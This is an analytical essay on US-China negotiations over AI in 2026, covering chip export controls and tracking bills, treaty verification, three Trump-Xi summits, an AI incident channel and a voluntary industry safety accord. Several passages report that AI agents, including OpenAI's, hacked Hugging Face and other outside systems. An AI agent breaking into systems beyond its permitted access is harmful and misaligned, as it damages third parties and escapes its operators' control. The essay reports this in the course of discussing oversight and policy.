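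A treaty could use the same design. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. A compute agreement could similarly reserve the best chips for whichever countries joined. But Sanders chose conditions that have little to do with frontier risks abroad. A country could meet them with union jobs and product reviews and still let a company train a dangerous model for internal use. Few countries would qualify at first, so many would have to look for another supplier. Only China would be likely to offer chips in large numbers, and the US could track fewer of the world's chips if they bought from China.

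The table compares what each measure would add to what the US government knows or controls.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the US government would gain | What a treaty body would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the planned defense package | The location of exported chips | Chips inside the US, and what any chip is doing |
| Rule on overseas data centers | In force since November 19 | Who rents large amounts of computing for Chinese companies | The same records for customers from every country |
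| AI Overwatch Act | In the planned defense package | A veto for Congress over chip licenses | Nearly everything, since a ban creates few records |
| MATCH Act | In the planned defense package | Some knowledge of machines in Chinese chip factories | The number of chips those factories make |
| Sanders's moratorium | Unlikely to pass | A halt to new American data centers, with public reports on existing ones | Counts of chips, and a similar halt in China |

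### Chips that no foreign authority tracks

These measures work only on chips that depend on American technology or on companies that obey American law. If China makes enough good chips of its own, its companies can train models on hardware that isn't in any American license or sales record.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some evidence of this on November 20. Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Blackwell, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. But Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build "their own chip stack," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind.

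The weak orders could have other causes. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limited China to half as many of each licensed chip as American customers received, and required buyers to screen their own users. Chinese companies might have ordered more on better terms. They still want American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centers. Beijing may be discouraging purchases that Chinese companies would like to make.

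Bessent also had a reason to call Chinese chips poor, since he was defending the administration's controls. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese output has probably grown since, but even at that level, a country far behind in chips could be a problem for a treaty. If 1 percent of those chips, or 2,000, went missing, and each was half as fast as an H100, together they could reach the 10²⁴ limit in less than two weeks. A treaty body would therefore need inspectors at Chinese chip factories, however well the US tracked its own exports.

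Chip controls may have sped up the growth of China's chip industry without causing it. China was already trying to make more of its own chips in 2015, seven years before the US began broadly restricting AI chips. If the US lifted the restrictions, Beijing would probably still pay for domestic chips, because it has learned how quickly it can lose access to foreign ones. European governments learned a similar lesson when Fable 5 went offline in June.

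Using tracking against China first could also make China less willing to accept it later in an agreement that covers both countries. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act appeared, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had security flaws that would let outsiders track them or shut them down. Beijing also denounced the plan to put the three chip bills in the defense package, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese official who has spent years warning companies that location checks are an American weapon would have trouble recommending the same checks in a treaty.

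China has begun to build a licensing system of its own. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

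These controls could help an agreement a little. Chinese officials would learn more about what their companies send abroad, and each government would have restrictions it could offer to relax. But China's draft and the American rules both cover exports, so a foreign inspector couldn't use either to learn what a company is training at home.

### Trading the controls for limits

The US could also restrict chips now so that it can later offer them to China in return for limits on dangerous AI. Patrick Dugan, who wants Republicans to write a grand bargain with China, would use the trade war in much the same way.

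The United States could sell China more chips in return for a promise to train less, since China could still use them to run existing models. Even the strict treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow that use, and they suggest offering access to computing for permitted uses as a reason to join. The sale could require that the chips stay in declared data centers with inspectors. This might be safer than a ban, because each inspected American chip could replace a Chinese chip that nobody outside the country had counted. But China would then have more chips to use if it left the agreement.

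The offer loses value as Chinese chips improve. Suppose the limits would cost China 50 points, the added safety would be worth 20, and unrestricted American chips would be worth 60 if China had none of its own. These numbers are invented. If Chinese factories can meet a share q of the country's needs, the American offer is worth only 60(1 − q), and China accepts as long as

60(1 − q) + 20 ≥ 50,

which means q can be no more than one half. Controls that speed up Chinese production therefore use up their own bargaining value, and a government that wants to trade them should do so early.

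If Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, the US has time to bargain. But if he is also right that Chinese buyers are ordering few H200s, an offer to sell them more is worth little, and the US might have to offer Blackwell chips.

The AI Overwatch Act would make that offer much harder. If it became law, the president could not promise Xi Jinping any Blackwell chips for at least 18 months unless Congress changed the law, and Congress could try to block licenses for lesser chips. Under Putnam's model, this constraint could have one advantage, because a president could honestly tell Xi that only a strong agreement would persuade Congress to relent. But Xi might reasonably doubt that Congress would relent at all. He would also want chips before he accepted limits, because Congress could cut off later deliveries. American officials would want the limits first, because they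 can't easily take back delivered chips. The two governments could exchange small shipments for small steps toward those limits, but Congress would then have many chances to stop the process.

The US has already relaxed its controls once without asking for limits on AI in return. The January rule set conditions on how many chips China could buy and who could use them, but not on how large a model anyone could train. A future license could include a training limit, but only if the administration valued that limit more than the sales or the lead it would give up.

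### Would nationalists accept lifting them?

Negotiators can trade away chip controls only if enough of the controls' supporters see them as a means to something else. Steve Bannon, who wants to quarantine American AI from the Chinese Communist Party, does not talk about them that way. He signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and might accept chip sales to China in exchange for one, but nothing in his remarks at the Pro-Human Assembly suggests that he would.

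The voters who share his view of China may be more flexible. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on December 3, 57 percent of Americans wanted the government to strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 percent were opposed, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Asked about their priorities for chip trade, 64 percent chose preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, and 24 percent chose letting American companies sell abroad. Because these questions set security against company sales, we can't infer from them how people would respond if China offered to limit its own AI in return. Someone who supports the controls to prevent a Chinese military advantage might accept a verified limit on Chinese AI as a better way to do that.

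Lifting the controls would also be politically difficult because it would enrich Nvidia. Nationalists who distrust both China and the AI companies would see it as benefiting both, which may make it harder to defend than a treaty that only restrained American companies. Nvidia has lobbied against chip restrictions before, and at the December hearing Banks accused it of spending $5 million to fight an earlier bill of his. A president could reduce this problem by taxing the sales heavily or by offering China something other than chips, such as lower tariffs.

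Democrats would not necessarily defend a president who made such an agreement either. During Xi's visit in September, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren supports all three chip bills and told the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged." A treaty that kept the tags and relaxed the bans might appeal to her more than to Bannon, since the chips could still be tracked.

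The easiest concession would be to stop adding restrictions while talks continue. A president would not have to let any new chips into China, and Beijing would gain some confidence that the US was not using the talks to buy time. Trump could offer this for Commerce Department rules but not on behalf of Congress, which was preparing its strictest chip controls yet in the weeks after he met Xi in Shenzhen.

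## What happened to US-China talks on AI as the backlash grew in 2026?

Trump met Xi Jinping three times between May and November 2026, as Americans grew angrier about data centers and AI companies disclosed that their agents had attacked outside systems. The May meeting produced no agreement on AI. By late November the two governments had a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but the leaders had agreed to nothing that limited what companies could build. American officials were also describing a shared view on military AI, but it had not appeared in writing.

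### Beijing in May

AI safety was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The two sides discussed working together on safety standards but reached no agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative said afterward that chip export controls had not come up.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists trade and investment agreements but does not mention AI. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans it had already promised to buy. The two governments also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

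Trump wanted to open China's market to American business, while Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington did not obstruct China's rise, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Washington research center CSIS thought Beijing was also trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). These aims gave China a reason to keep talking about AI whether or not it wanted limits on the technology.

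Chinese academics were more hopeful. A governance center at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the meeting had helped make strategic dialogue on AI more pragmatic, and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. The September meeting gave that view some support.

### Washington in September

Expectations for Xi's visit to Washington were low. A former Trump administration official told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*).

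The US and China discussed AI as part of their trade talks. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss economic issues, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent focused on setting up a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

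Xi visited from September 23 to 25. Late on the last night, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China published the same two commitments the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

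Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel also depends on companies to notice incidents, and OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. If the agents had hacked a Chinese hospital instead, American officials could not have warned Beijing until they knew about it.

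The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but China's announcement still called it artificial intelligence. The American term makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is, since neither government said it would discuss the kind of ban Sanders wants.

China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump was less enthusiastic, saying at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

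### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

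The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, by comparison, would impose daily fines for noncompliance.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was only "a start." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

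In Sacks's view, American companies can govern themselves, so the government needs neither a new law nor a treaty to restrain them. But no Chinese company signed the accord, and an accident at one could still harm Americans. Self-policing also depends on executives acting on problems that internal teams can find but can't force them to address. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

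A voluntary accord is also of limited use in negotiations. American officials can describe these controls to China's, but they cannot promise that the companies will keep them in place. China could object to any deal that relied on the accord because American companies could exempt themselves from it, much as Dodge and Hochberg object to deals that rely on Chinese law.

By October 2, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The US-China dialogue on AI was then a week old. He was probably rejecting cooperation that went further than the dialogue, because his officials kept preparing for its next meeting.

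### Shenzhen in November

Bessent described those preparations in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command." He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Less than a week later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

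Trump and Xi were there for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the gathering that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements," which leaders had to manage carefully. He then said the US opposed, and would not allow, regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) cites White House pool reports that he opposed "robust regulation," but Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026) cites CBS News, which heard "globalist regulation." "Globalist" would match his speech to the United Nations in September. It would also limit his objection to rules from abroad, whereas "robust" would make it apply to laws passed by Congress as well.

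Xi called AI and the digital economy engines of growth and urged countries to adopt AI more widely. China's official account of his roughly hour-long meeting with Trump, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account doesn't attribute any view on AI to Trump, and it doesn't mention guardrails or military AI. The main joint commitment it records is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

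American accounts went further. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails." Neither phrase specifies what companies or military commanders should do differently.

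Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," AsiaOne reported. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." These could be very different commitments. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but probably doesn't carry out a major military action. A human could also be "involved" just by approving a machine-generated list of targets without time to check it.

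Even so, this would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). The Beijing summit also gave reason to doubt one side's account. The White House said afterward that the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that Chinese statements affirmed neither. Xi's general call for human control makes Bessent's account plausible, but it would not bind a Chinese commander.

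| Meeting | Agreed in writing on AI | Described by one government only | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Nothing | Nothing firm | Aircraft, farm goods and two new boards |
| Washington, September 23–25 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The use of the term "super intelligence" | A plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Chinese imports of American coal |
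| Shenzhen, November 19 | Nothing announced | Guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | No specific terms |

The results so far involve a hotline, a possible exchange of testing methods and an unwritten understanding on military use. These are the three least demanding forms of coordination on a scale from a hotline to a halt in AI development. The two governments have announced nothing on counting chips, inspecting data centers or limiting training.

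### A nationalist government that favors AI companies

Trump rejects global AI rules in the name of sovereignty and protects the AI companies. Bannon and Hawley are also nationalists, but they want the state to restrain those companies. We therefore can't predict how a government will treat its AI industry from its nationalism alone. In his treatment of business, Trump is closer to the European parties De Cleen studied, which mostly spare their own nation's business leaders.

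He has also used suspicion of China to defend the industry at home. By September 1 he was saying that China was driving Americans' anger at data centers, though some nearby residents disputed this, according to a headline carried by The Star. If his supporters believe him, they may see a neighbor who complains about noise and electricity bills as a tool of Beijing. Nationalists who dislike both China and the AI companies would then have to choose which to oppose first.

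Trump objects to foreign rules, but not to every foreign agreement. The channel with China gives no international body any authority, and either president can stop using it. The permanent organization that Scher and colleagues propose is much closer to what Trump told the United Nations he opposed.

China has publicly taken the opposite position. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning about regulation in Shenzhen with Xi's call for human control. Beijing's position is less strict than this contrast suggests, since according to Stan it had dismissed the AI industry's own proposal to slow down as fearmongering. Xi risks little by supporting cooperation on safety while Trump refuses anything that would bind either country.

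### How nationalists responded

Before Xi arrived, Bannon had called for a quarantine of American AI from China. A hotline doesn't break the quarantine, because the US can report an accident without handing over any technology. Exchanging testing methods comes closer to breaking it, because a developer can also use a good test for a dangerous ability to measure how well a new training method works.

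Some conservatives accepted limited talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, concluded that strategic competition with China had not changed and that future meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. The September agreement fits that description well.

The strongest reported criticism came in November and was more about Trump's warmth toward Xi and Nvidia than about the AI dialogue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after the New York Times reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets were compromised. Trump then backed Huang's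 return. Political Wire's *Trump's Embrace of Xi and Huang Stuns China Critics* (2026) quotes the Times calling Trump's actions a "shocking rebuff" to the officials and lawmakers of both parties who want a confrontational approach to Beijing.

The Times also reported that Republicans might now challenge Trump's China policy more vigorously, because Democrats were accusing him of putting corporate profit ahead of national security. That accusation could unite people who distrust the companies with people who distrust China. The two groups could more easily agree to restrict Nvidia's sales, as Congress was preparing to do within days, than agree on a treaty.

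Trump's warmth toward Xi could also weaken the advantage hawks have in selling agreements at home. He was more hawkish toward China in his first term, but a senator who now thinks he trusts Xi too much would see his signature as weaker evidence that a deal is sound. Skeptics of a deal would find little reassurance in Trump's remark to Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

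### Did pressure at home bring Trump to the table?

If the backlash pushed Trump toward safety talks, the talks should have produced results on AI as public alarm rose, and he should have advertised those results to worried voters. The timing fits this explanation. The May fact sheet did not mention AI. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and in September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

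Trump's conduct fits less well. The White House published the agreement late on a Friday night, when voters were unlikely to notice it. Trump announced the voluntary accord with much more ceremony, surrounded by the executives who had signed it. Public alarm may therefore have made him want to show that someone was dealing with AI's dangers, while the companies' promises let him do so without depending on China.

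The accidents could also have influenced officials directly. A Treasury secretary who learns that American AI agents are breaking into other organizations' systems has good reason to want a direct channel to Beijing, regardless of public opinion. AI safety was on the agenda in May, before the Hugging Face attack, and American officials were still talking about guardrails after the election. This sequence suggests that accidents and public concern helped, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

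### Did hostility to China keep the results thin?

If hostility was the main obstacle, we would expect the US to have refused anything that might help China or require trusting it, but to have been freer to restrain companies at home. Some facts fit this explanation. The Commerce Department tightened chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He promised no inspections or exchange of technical secrets.

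But Trump's accord with American companies was also weak, although it required no trust in China. Fear of China may explain this too, because Trump thinks strict domestic rules would make the US lose its lead. The reason he gave in September for resisting guardrails supports that explanation. Even so, the obstacle is the belief that safety rules slow down the leading country, which someone could hold without any special dislike of China.

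Hostility also seems unlikely to be the main reason the talks achieved little. In Shenzhen, Trump was on good terms with Xi and willing to ignore the China critics in both parties, yet the meeting produced no written commitment on AI. China may not have asked for much. Xi was promoting faster adoption of AI, and Beijing had rejected the industry's call to slow down. Two governments that both want to keep building AI would agree to little even if they trusted each other.

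### Did trade and company interests decide the outcome?

If this view is right, the terms should be detailed on trade and vague on AI, economic officials should run the talks, and the companies should be content with the outcome. Most of the record fits. The May and September agreements included figures for aircraft, farm goods, tariffs and coal, but none for AI. Bessent ran the AI talks alongside the trade talks. Huang attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, and Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was expected at the state dinner for Xi.

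Trade also helps explain why the presidents kept meeting when they had little to announce on AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. He said a deal could build trust and help Trump in farming states after the Republicans' midterm losses. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers.

The chip trade fits less well. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, according to Stan. This cost Nvidia sales that the US government had approved. The Commerce Department's November rule then threatened more of Nvidia's business. A policy designed only to please the chip industry would not have included that rule.

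The AI companies also want different things from the government. Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, while Nvidia earns more when its customers build faster. Neither trade nor profit obviously explains the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. That understanding came from the only one of the three meetings to produce no specific trade terms.

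Trade probably explains why the talks continued. Trump's wish to protect the American industry explains the lack of binding limits better than hostility to China does, because he also refused such limits at home. When the governments first put something in writing, they most likely chose an incident channel because of accidents and public alarm. Three meetings are too few to rule out a different mix of causes, especially since the same few people attended all of them.

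Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report suggests that tariffs will dominate, because the two governments still have to settle the planned cuts, and Ng notes that their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. A focus on tariffs would fit any of these explanations, so a written text on human control of military AI would be more informative. Such a text would burden AI companies very little, and the survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that the public would support it, so a failure to agree on one would be hard to blame on the companies alone.
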